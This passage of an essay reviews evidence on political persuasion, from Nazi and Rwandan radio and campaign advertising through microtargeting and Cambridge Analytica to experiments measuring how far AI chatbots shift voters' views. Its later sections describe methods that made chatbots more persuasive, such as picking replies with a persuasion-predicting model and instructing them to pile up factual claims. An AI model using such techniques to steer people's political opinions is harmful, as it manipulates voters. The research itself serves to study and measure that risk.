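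They did find exceptions. Contact long before an election can change people's preferences, but the change fades before they vote. Campaigns have also had some success when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to find such voters. In one state, this gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. These findings don't cover turnout, and a canvasser who can't change anyone's preferred candidate may still get supporters to the polls.

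Television campaign advertisements have a small effect on how people rate candidates. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports an experiment from each of 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants saw one or two current campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement. In all, the experiments tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved the share who intended to vote for the candidate by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

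Coppock and his colleagues found little sign that this small average hid large effects in opposite directions, as an average for Nazi radio might have. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and viewers in swing states responded much like viewers elsewhere. Democrats, but not Republicans, responded more to advertisements for their own side. Even an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would have raised a candidate's rating by only about 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

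The weekly results also show how easily people could come to believe in a winning formula. By chance alone, some weeks produced large effects and others produced effects in the wrong direction. If the researchers had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four, including a large success and a large failure, and might have looked for a reason for the difference.

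In a field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed digital advertisements in randomly chosen areas and checked the official election results. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times and had a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

### Why the radio stations did more

The radio studies and the campaign studies mostly measure different things. People who could receive Coughlin's broadcasts heard him for years, and Wang compared them with people who heard him less or not at all. An advertising experiment compares people who saw one more advertisement with people who had already seen all the others. That one advertisement can have a small effect even if the whole campaign has a large one.

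The total effect of a campaign could be large even though each advertisement does little. Hewitt et al. (2024) cite research suggesting that small effects per person can add up to enough to matter in a close election. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck did not find that advertisements work better outside the swing states, where people see far fewer of them. This counts against the idea that advertisements do little only because voters have already seen so many.

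Opponents are another part of the explanation. In a presidential election, both parties have the money to answer each other's messages quickly, and most voters have known for years which party they prefer. German radio gives the best evidence of what happens when one side's messages go unanswered. The towns and listeners were largely the same before and after January 1933, and radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed when control of the stations changed hands. But Hitler gained control of the police at the same time as the radio and was soon arresting his opponents, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the broadcasts alone.

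Propaganda also tends to work better on people who already partly agree with it. Coughlin was most effective among his fellow Catholics, and Nazi broadcasts were most effective in places with long-established antisemitism. Danning lists similar findings, including one that access to broadband increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism. Another study he cites found that Croatian villages with good reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties, an effect the Serbian broadcasters presumably did not intend. But agreement is not enough by itself, since Democratic advertisements hardly affected the Democrats who watched them.

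Finally, German and Rwandan listeners had reason to expect that the authorities would reward what the radio urged, or at least allow it. A person with a grudge gains from denouncing someone only if the police will act on it. Force can also make people act on a message without making them believe it. An American who disliked the car insurance advertisement could ignore it, but a Rwandan who refused to join a militia might have to explain himself to its members.

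### Are people hard to fool?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks most propaganda is weak because of how communication evolved. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that if speakers could easily deceive listeners to their own advantage, listeners would have done better to stop listening, and communication would have died out. It survived because people developed ways to check what others tell them. They compare it with what they already believe, ask for reasons, and keep track of who has been right before and who has something to gain. Mercier calls this "open vigilance", and he thinks it makes people too stubborn more often than too trusting.

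Mercier accepts that people hold absurd beliefs, but argues that these beliefs often have little effect on how they act. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children prisoner for a ring of powerful abusers. Many Americans told pollsters that they believed something of the kind, but only one man arrived with a rifle to free the children. Others gave the restaurant a one-star review, which isn't what most people would do if they really thought children were imprisoned there. On Mercier's account, propaganda mostly gives people reasons for what they already want to think or do.

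This fits the campaign experiments and the backfire in Germany very well. It even fits much of what happened in Rwanda, where listeners had good grounds to believe that the government would let them kill. Coughlin is harder to explain. His listeners could hear the other side and gained nothing obvious by following him, yet he turned them against a president he had once urged them to support. Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, is also hard to explain. His investors had good reason to be careful with their money, and some were professionals, but the fraud lasted for decades and they lost billions of dollars.

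Mercier can reply that these people were vigilant but misplaced their trust. Catholics had reason to trust a priest, and Madoff's clients knew others who had been receiving steady returns from him for years. The reply is plausible, but it implies that open vigilance protects people much better from strangers than from someone they have relied on for years, because anyone who builds up a good enough record can get past it. And if every successful deception counts as a case of reasonable trust, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

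### Persuading without a monopoly

A newcomer who can't silence opponents should therefore expect to persuade few people with any single message. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choices at less than one percentage point. It also notes that outside experiments, people meet many competing messages and can avoid sources they don't like. Talking to people individually doesn't solve the problem, because many of the contacts that Kalla and Broockman studied were conversations with canvassers.

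The newcomer would do better to become a source that people return to by choice, as Coughlin did. This takes longer, and he can lose people's trust if they catch him lying. He would also need to pick his subject carefully. In 1936 Coughlin persuaded some Americans to turn against the president, but he did not persuade them to vote for William Lemke.

A government that already controls the news and the police is in a much stronger position than a company or a party in a free country. It can keep rivals off the air, punish people who act against it and repeat a message for years. Persuasive AI would add to these powers, whereas a company or party would have to use it against opponents who can buy it too.

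## Did targeting messages with personal data work before chatbots?

Most of the advertisements and broadcasts in these studies were the same for everyone. If a message persuades better when it fits the person, that could be why most advertisements have so little effect. Advertisers and campaigns tried to fit messages to people for years before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested how well this worked.

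Suppose a gym chain wants more members. It infers from people's online activity, such as the pages they like on Facebook, that Maria is outgoing and Tom is shy. It then pays a platform to show Maria a picture of a crowded dance class and Tom a picture of a man lifting weights alone. This is microtargeting, which means using data about people to choose which message each person or small group receives. Researchers call it psychological targeting when the data concern inferred personality or motives instead of age, location or political party.

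A mistake at any step can spoil the result. Tom may be shy on Facebook but the loudest person in the pub. He may be shy and still prefer the dance class. The platform may also show the picture meant for him mostly to people who already belong to a gym.

### What Likes reveal about one person

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how much a stranger could learn from Facebook Likes, which were then public by default. They studied 58,466 American volunteers, who averaged about 170 Likes each. Most had also taken a personality test.

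The researchers made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They put a 1 where the volunteer had liked the item and a 0 everywhere else. Many of the columns overlapped, because people who like one heavy metal band tend to like others, so the researchers used a standard mathematical technique to compress each person's row into 100 numbers. They then fitted equations that predicted each trait from those numbers and checked the predictions on volunteers they had left out of the fitting.

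Some clues were obvious, such as Democrats liking Barack Obama, but one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers classed as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the predictions had to rely on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears.

Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly picked which was which 85% of the time. Labelling people one at a time is harder. If the parties were equally large and the model's scores followed bell curves, it would label about 77% of individuals correctly.

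Personality was harder to predict than party. The researchers measured accuracy here with a correlation, which is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. It was 0.43 for openness (a taste for novelty over convention) and 0.40 for extraversion. For the other personality traits and satisfaction with life, it was between 0.17 and 0.30. Later reviews found somewhat better results for some traits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 across the five main personality traits.

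A correlation of 0.43 allows only a rough guess about any one person. If a campaign used it to divide people into a more open half and a less open half, it would put about 64% of them in the right half, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. If a woman's Likes score higher for openness than those of 84% of people, the best guess is that she is more open than 67% of people, and there is nearly a one in three chance that she is less open than average.

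The predictions were weak partly because the test was unreliable. When people took the same short questionnaire twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes predicted openness almost as well as an earlier score did. For the other traits, Likes did about half as well as an earlier score.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a similar model's judgments with those of people who knew the volunteers. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed ten Likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227. The computer's judgments correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgments.

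"More accurate" here means better at guessing how someone fills in a questionnaire. A husband may do badly at that and still know which subjects make his wife stop listening, and that knowledge is far more useful for persuading her.

Companies also already know many people's age, sex and address, so Likes are useful to them only for what they add. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) found that Likes and status updates explained 6 to 16% of the variation in income beyond what such background facts could explain.

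### What Cambridge Analytica had

Cambridge Analytica, a brand of the British company SCL, made the best-known attempt at psychological targeting. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it could swing voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the company's computers and spent three years investigating. In October 2020 the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, sent Parliament her conclusions in a letter, ICO (2020).

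The company got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge. About 300,000 people used his app, which included a personality quiz. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, so by Facebook's estimate the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. In June 2014, Kogan's company agreed to sell SCL the data, or predictions made from it. The material it passed on eventually covered about 30 million registered American voters.

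SCL claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration. The largest collection it listed had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, mostly ordinary consumer data that anyone could buy. The personality data consisted of ten data points on each of 30 million people.

The investigators also found no secret method. SCL's analysts mostly used free, widely available software to predict things like party loyalty, then grouped similar people so campaigns could advertise to them. The models had some success with the people whose data had gone into building them, but the ICO thought they were likely much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

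Denham suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, but her office could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data in its advertisements. Her office investigated how SCL handled data, not whether its advertisements worked, and the findings do not show that the advertisements changed any votes.

The letter also rejected the popular belief that the company had helped win the Brexit referendum. Kogan's data for SCL were about American voters, and SCL had done little for the Leave side beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the European Union. The belief has survived, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a later study of targeted messages, still lists the Vote Leave campaign among the company's clients.

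Byline Times (2020) objected that newspapers had treated the letter as a full official report when it was a limited reply to questions from MPs. It also argued that well-informed critics had never alleged the Brexit connection. The letter doesn't clear SCL of wrongdoing. The ICO had successfully prosecuted the company for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, and Nix received a seven-year ban from running companies. Several senior figures also refused to be interviewed, so the investigators may have missed things, but that is no reason to believe the company's marketing claims.

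### When targeting can help

Targeting can help only if people's responses differ enough that different messages work best on different people. If the same message worked best on everyone, even a company that knew everyone's personality perfectly would gain nothing from targeting.

Suppose a campaign has two messages and two groups of equal size to persuade. The table shows how many points each message moves each group.

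| What the campaign does | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone message A | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Sends everyone message B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sends each group its better message | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Does the same, but misclassifies a quarter of each group | 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.125 |

Without data on individuals, the campaign should send everyone message A, which moves people by 3.0 points on average. Perfect targeting would move them by 3.5 points, so personal data can add at most half a point here. If message B moved Group 2 by only 1 point, message A would be better for both groups and the data would add nothing, even though the groups would still respond differently.

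Mistakes quickly use up the gain. Someone in Group 1 who gets message B by mistake moves by 2 points less, and someone in Group 2 who gets message A moves by 1 point less. If the campaign misclassifies a share m of each group, the average is therefore

3.5 − 1.5m.

With a quarter misclassified, this is 3.125. With a third misclassified, it is 3.0, the same as sending everyone message A, and with more than a third, targeting does worse than that.

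Now suppose the groups are the more open and less open halves of the population, and the campaign predicts openness from Likes with a correlation of 0.43. It will put 36% of people in the wrong half and move people by an average of 2.96 points, slightly less than if it had not used the data.

A more careful campaign would send message B only to people who are more than two-thirds likely to be in Group 2, since above that point its expected effect is larger than message A's. If openness and the predictions follow bell curves, about 18% of people qualify. The average effect then rises to about 3.05 points, an increase that is a tenth of the gain from perfect targeting. Other numbers would give other results, but the example shows why a prediction can be much better than chance and still be nearly useless for persuasion.

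### Advertisements matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tried psychological targeting on real customers. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers looked up which Likes tended to go with which traits. For example, people who liked "Making People Laugh" were more extraverted than average, and people who liked "Stargate" were more introverted.

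In the largest of their three studies, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women for a week. They wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both sets to both audiences. Women who saw an advertisement matched to their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one. Matching did not change how often they clicked.

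The figure of 1.54 overstates what an advertiser would gain, because it compares matched advertisements with mismatched ones. An advertiser who didn't match them would more realistically show all the women whichever set worked better overall, which here was the set for introverts. The researchers' counts work out to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women reached with matched advertisements and 9.8 with mismatched ones, but showing everyone the advertisements for introverts would have led to 13.6. Compared with that, matching raised sales by 11%, not 54%, and with only 390 purchases in the whole study, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

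The second study advertised a crossword app to people with high and low openness. Matching the advertisement to the person's openness raised installations by 31% compared with mismatching. However, the advertisement for people low in openness did at least as well as the other one with both audiences, so the developer could have shown it to everyone without losing installations. Among people high in openness, 0.54% of those who saw that advertisement installed the app, compared with 0.48% of those who saw the one meant for them.

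The third study had a better comparison, testing a game's usual advertisement, which promised intense action, against a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. The game's audience was unusually introverted, and the calmer version raised the share who installed it from 0.32% to 0.37%. The researchers argue that the calmer advertisement's general appeal doesn't fully explain the increase.

In 2018 the marketing researchers Eckles, Gordon and Johnson pointed out another problem with all three studies. Facebook did not assign people to the advertisements at random, and some people may have seen more than one version. Its software is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it. If one advertisement reached keener shoppers than another, its sales would be higher even if the wording made no difference. Braun and Schwartz (2021) call this difference in audiences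 "divergent delivery".

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her colleagues agreed that such software can distort field studies, but thought it very unlikely to explain their results, because it would have had to favour matched advertisements over mismatched ones in studies with different designs. That is a reasonable defence, though software that learns who responds to what might do that. The clicks in the beauty study don't show which explanation is right, since one might expect matching to raise clicks either if Facebook had steered each advertisement towards likely clickers or if the wording appealed to the right women.

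The reply recommended repeating the research with Facebook's newer A/B testing tool, which compares advertisements. But Yann Cornil, a marketing researcher quoted by his university's business school, UBC Sauder, warns that this tool doesn't assign people to advertisements truly at random either. The three studies therefore give some evidence that people respond differently to different advertisements, but only weak evidence that targeting by personality works better than showing everyone one good advertisement.

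### Matching a message or avoiding the wrong one

Psychologists have run many experiments in which they, rather than a platform, decide who sees which message. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) collects 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals or values. Research of this kind has generally found that matched messages persuade better.

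Studies commonly mix up the benefit of a matched message with the harm of a mismatched one. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) ran two experiments to separate the two effects. For example, appealing to conservative values when speaking to a liberal did more harm than appealing to liberal values did good. A neutral message can therefore be the better choice, particularly for a campaign that often misjudges its audience.

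*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested real political advertisements that British Facebook users had seen between 2019 and 2021. The researchers used a language model to judge which advertisements would appeal to people high or low in openness, then showed participants some that matched their personality and some that didn't. The matched advertisements were more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned participants that someone might be targeting them. Openness evidently affects how people respond to political messages, but here too the researchers compared matched advertisements only with mismatched ones.

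### One trait was enough

In all these studies, someone used a theory of personality to decide which message should suit whom. The alternative is to test messages on many people and train a model on the results to predict who responds to what (Harukawa, 2021). *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason to prefer this approach. It analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements were clearly better than others, but common theories of persuasion did little to help predict which.

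MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes how Ben Tappin and his colleagues used the testing method to measure the gain from political microtargeting. They first showed more than 23,000 people either a video advertisement for one of two policies or only basic information about it. The policies were an immigration reform, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, and a universal basic income. The researchers then used people's answers to model which advertisements worked best on which people.

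The researchers then tested several strategies on more than 5,000 new people. Some people saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one chosen at random, and some saw the one the model predicted would work best on someone like them. Unlike the beauty study, this experiment compared targeting with the best single message.

Targeting people by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement. If that advertisement raised support by 2 points, for example, targeting would raise it by as much as 3.4 points, which is still a small change in opinion. The gain differed greatly between the two policies, and a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign found a smaller gain.

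Using up to four characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, added nothing. This is a problem for the argument from data, which is based on the assumption that the more a machine knows about you, the better it can persuade you. Most of the benefit came from facts that campaigns have used for decades and that many Americans make public themselves.

The extra characteristics might have helped if the researchers had tested the advertisements on more people. With four characteristics, there are many more kinds of person, so the model has fewer examples of each to learn from and will choose the wrong advertisement more often. A shop can keep learning from its sales, but David Rand, one of the researchers, notes that campaigns find it much harder to learn how their advertisements affected anyone's vote.

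Extra data has helped in at least one other setting. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* studied messages that encouraged people to choose efficient light bulbs. Targeting on twenty characteristics lowered a measure of energy use from 1.88 under the best single message to 1.84. Targeting on only ten lowered it from 1.87 to 1.86.

The evidence that targeted political messages work is weaker outside surveys. During the 2018 American midterm elections, Haenschen (2022) ran a Facebook experiment with 871,479 people in Texas to test whether advertisements about particular issues would get them to vote. Overall, the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout. Only one of the four messages, about abortion rights and women's healthcare, had a detectable effect. It raised turnout by 1.66 percentage points in competitive districts, mostly among women.

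This message could plausibly have moved these women, but chance could also produce this result. Testing four messages in two kinds of district gives eight comparisons. Even if none of the messages worked anywhere, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one comparison would look statistically significant.

### Choosing whom to contact

Personal data can also help a campaign that has only one message. Suppose the campaign in the table has only message A and can afford to reach half the population. If it picks people at random, it moves them by 3 points on average. If it contacts only Group 1, it moves them by 4. The extra point comes from not spending money on people who respond less, and the campaign gains it without changing the message or learning anything about how to persuade people.

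Much of what people call microtargeting is of this kind. Working America gained votes by finding persuadable people for its canvassers to visit. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked for both SCL and Vote Leave, sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed, according to the ICO. Vote Leave gave the firm people's personal data, and the firm used it to have Facebook find others who resembled them.

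Choosing whom to contact can also help keep people from voting. In 2016 a Russian organisation posing as an African American group bought Facebook advertisements urging people not to vote and aimed them at users interested in topics such as Martin Luther King. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recorded the advertisements that thousands of Americans saw on their own computers in the six weeks before that election, and checked official records to see who had voted. Messages discouraging people from voting were most common among non-white voters in majority non-white counties in closely contested states.

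Among people who saw these advertisements, 65.9% voted, compared with 67.8% of similar people who did not see them. The gap was much larger in the groups that the advertisements targeted most. It was about 17 percentage points for non-white voters in those counties, although the estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

This was not an experiment, but the researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past voting, and found no similar gap in 2012 turnout. Still, the advertisers may have targeted people who were already losing interest in the election. The comparison group also included people who had seen ordinary political advertisements, which were associated with higher turnout. People who saw the discouraging messages did not vote significantly less than people who saw no political advertisements, so other campaigns may have caused some of the gap by encouraging the comparison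 group to vote.

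## How persuasive are AI chatbots, and why?

Unlike even a perfectly targeted advertisement, a chatbot can answer people's questions, ask what they think, respond to what they say and try another argument if the first one fails.

The first tests gave little reason to think this would make AI unusually persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with humans. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But in some studies people read a short message by GPT-3, an early language model, and in others they talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much later one. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and seven studies were too few to show why.

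*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. Much larger experiments later that year found that conversation did help, and also tested what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others.

### Size, training and instructions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

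A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. A conversation also gives people more than 200 words to read, so the gain may come from the extra text rather than the back-and-forth.

Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But developers train models further after this initial training, for example to make them more helpful, and this later stage could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

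The researchers then tried to train models to be more persuasive. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For freely available Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 points. It made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group without much computing power could build a persuasive chatbot. For commercial models, which were already more persuasive, the method added only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference.

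The researchers also randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, and these affected how persuasive it was. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Psychologists have recommended moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening, but both did worse than the basic instruction. The chatbots may have carried out these methods badly, so skilled humans might still use them effectively.

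Personal data added less than half a point. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the best combination of the features they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

### Elections and advertisements

Most people have stronger opinions about presidential candidates than about policies, which makes those opinions harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change them during three national elections. Participants rated their preference from 0 (full support for one candidate) to 100 (full support for the rival), then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two. According to Nature Asia (2025), they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

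Among the 2,306 participants in the United States, talking with the chatbot that supported Donald Trump left people 2.9 points further towards him than talking with the one that supported Kamala Harris. The gap was about 10 points in Canada, where the chatbots supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and about 10 in Poland, where they supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so if they were equally persuasive, each moved Canadians by about 5 points.

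Some people also changed how they said they would vote. In Canada, the share who intended to vote for Poilievre was 9.8 percentage points higher after talking to the chatbot that favoured him than after talking to the one that favoured Carney. In the United States, the corresponding differences were two or three percentage points.

The American effect was small probably because voters already knew so much about the candidates, especially Trump. The chatbots changed opinions far more on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without extreme views on it, those who talked with the chatbot arguing for it ended up 23 points more supportive than those who talked with the one arguing against it.

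The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This comparison favors the chatbot because it uses only voters who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, and the chatbots worked best on such voters. The advertising figure also comes from earlier experiments with different participants.

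Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. The video raised the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

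The chatbots had much more opportunity to persuade than the advertisements. They wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while a speaker says about 150 a minute. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots are more persuasive per minute than advertisements.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared three newer models and Grok 4, which they had also tested in the first. Each model argued against the participant's existing view on immigration or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement with its side the most, by 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These averages are imprecise, but Claude was also the most persuasive in the first experiment and Grok the least. On the minimum wage alone, the gap between Claude and Grok was 6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

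### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with skilled people, a higher standard than advertisements. Participants in Britain discussed one of ten policies with a partner by text for about 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI to use information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

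There were four groups of human persuaders:

- random laypeople, whom the researchers recruited online;
- selected laypeople, who were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament;
- elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of whom had been world champions;
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

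The debaters chose the ten policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
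| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of these people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model, which fits the ranking by Chen and colleagues.

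In a second study, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They could also see how much each of those conversations had changed someone's mind. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but shifted people's views by only 1 point more, a difference that could be due to chance.

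The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. In the first study, it had led the debaters by 6.0 points, so coaching may have closed about a third of the gap. The lead in the table is 4.6 points because the table combines all the studies.

The researchers also held the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

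The conditions were not quite equal. Conversations with the slowed AI averaged 6.4 exchanges, against 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the AI wrote roughly a quarter more words. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, so a campaign worker with a file of ready answers would be faster.

In these typed conversations, the AI met the definition of superhuman persuasion compared with the humans in the study. But debaters train to impress judges, which is a different skill from changing strangers' minds, and here they did only about a point better than the winners of an online tournament. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes typical professionals from the best humans, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person. No politician of that kind took part, and no one tried to persuade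 a friend. People may be more willing to listen to someone they already trust than to any stranger.

### Does the number of claims explain the advantage?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it gave people more information. They used software to count checkable factual claims, such as "the scheme costs £2 billion a year", and found about 37 per conversation for the AI at full speed and about 12 for the slowed AI. They call this explanation the claim-density account. It predicts that a persuader who makes more claims, whether human or machine, will change more minds.

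To test this, they compared 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or the slowed AI. For each group, they plotted the average number of claims against the average change in opinion. A line through the points had an R² of 0.89, so it accounted for 89% of the variation in average opinion change between groups. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone.

The R² of 89% describes 13 averages, and it could be this high even if the number of claims explained very little about why one person changed their mind and another didn't. The groups also differed in other ways that may have affected persuasion, so the R² doesn't show that claims caused 89% of the persuasion, or that adding claims to a message would make it more persuasive.

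Slowing the AI is better evidence, because the researchers randomly chose who talked with the slowed version. But slowing it changed the length of the messages, the waiting time and the number of claims at once. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by 6 or 7 points. Waiting a minute and a half for two sentences might well make people less receptive. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that length alone isn't the explanation.

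The results for the coached debaters suggest that the number of claims alone doesn't explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI while making fewer than half as many claims. Either their claims were better chosen or something else about their messages made up the difference.

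Extra claims also seem to matter less once there are many. In their earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the full-speed AI's 25 extra claims would have given it a 7.5-point advantage over the slowed version, but its advantage was only 4.2 points.

Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by forbidding some chatbots to use them. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This answered the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, who had objected that the American experiment's evidence on strategies was only correlational. Two of them, Vargiu and Nai, added that the chatbots had been polite and factual because their instructions told them to be.

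Chen and colleagues are not convinced that the ban isolates the effect of facts, because it may make a chatbot worse in general. For example, a chatbot that has to avoid facts might also sound evasive when it makes other kinds of argument.

Their own experiments give the strongest evidence against the claim-density account. They randomly told some chatbots to use information, the instruction that had worked so well in Britain, and told others simply to persuade. Overall, the instruction didn't help. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but made GPT-5 less persuasive. GPT-5 raised agreement by 20.4 percentage points without the instruction and 11.0 with it.

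An AI model also rated each conversation for its use of ten strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers had no detectable relation to how much people were persuaded. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relation. That could easily be a result of persuasion instead of a cause, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is starting to agree.

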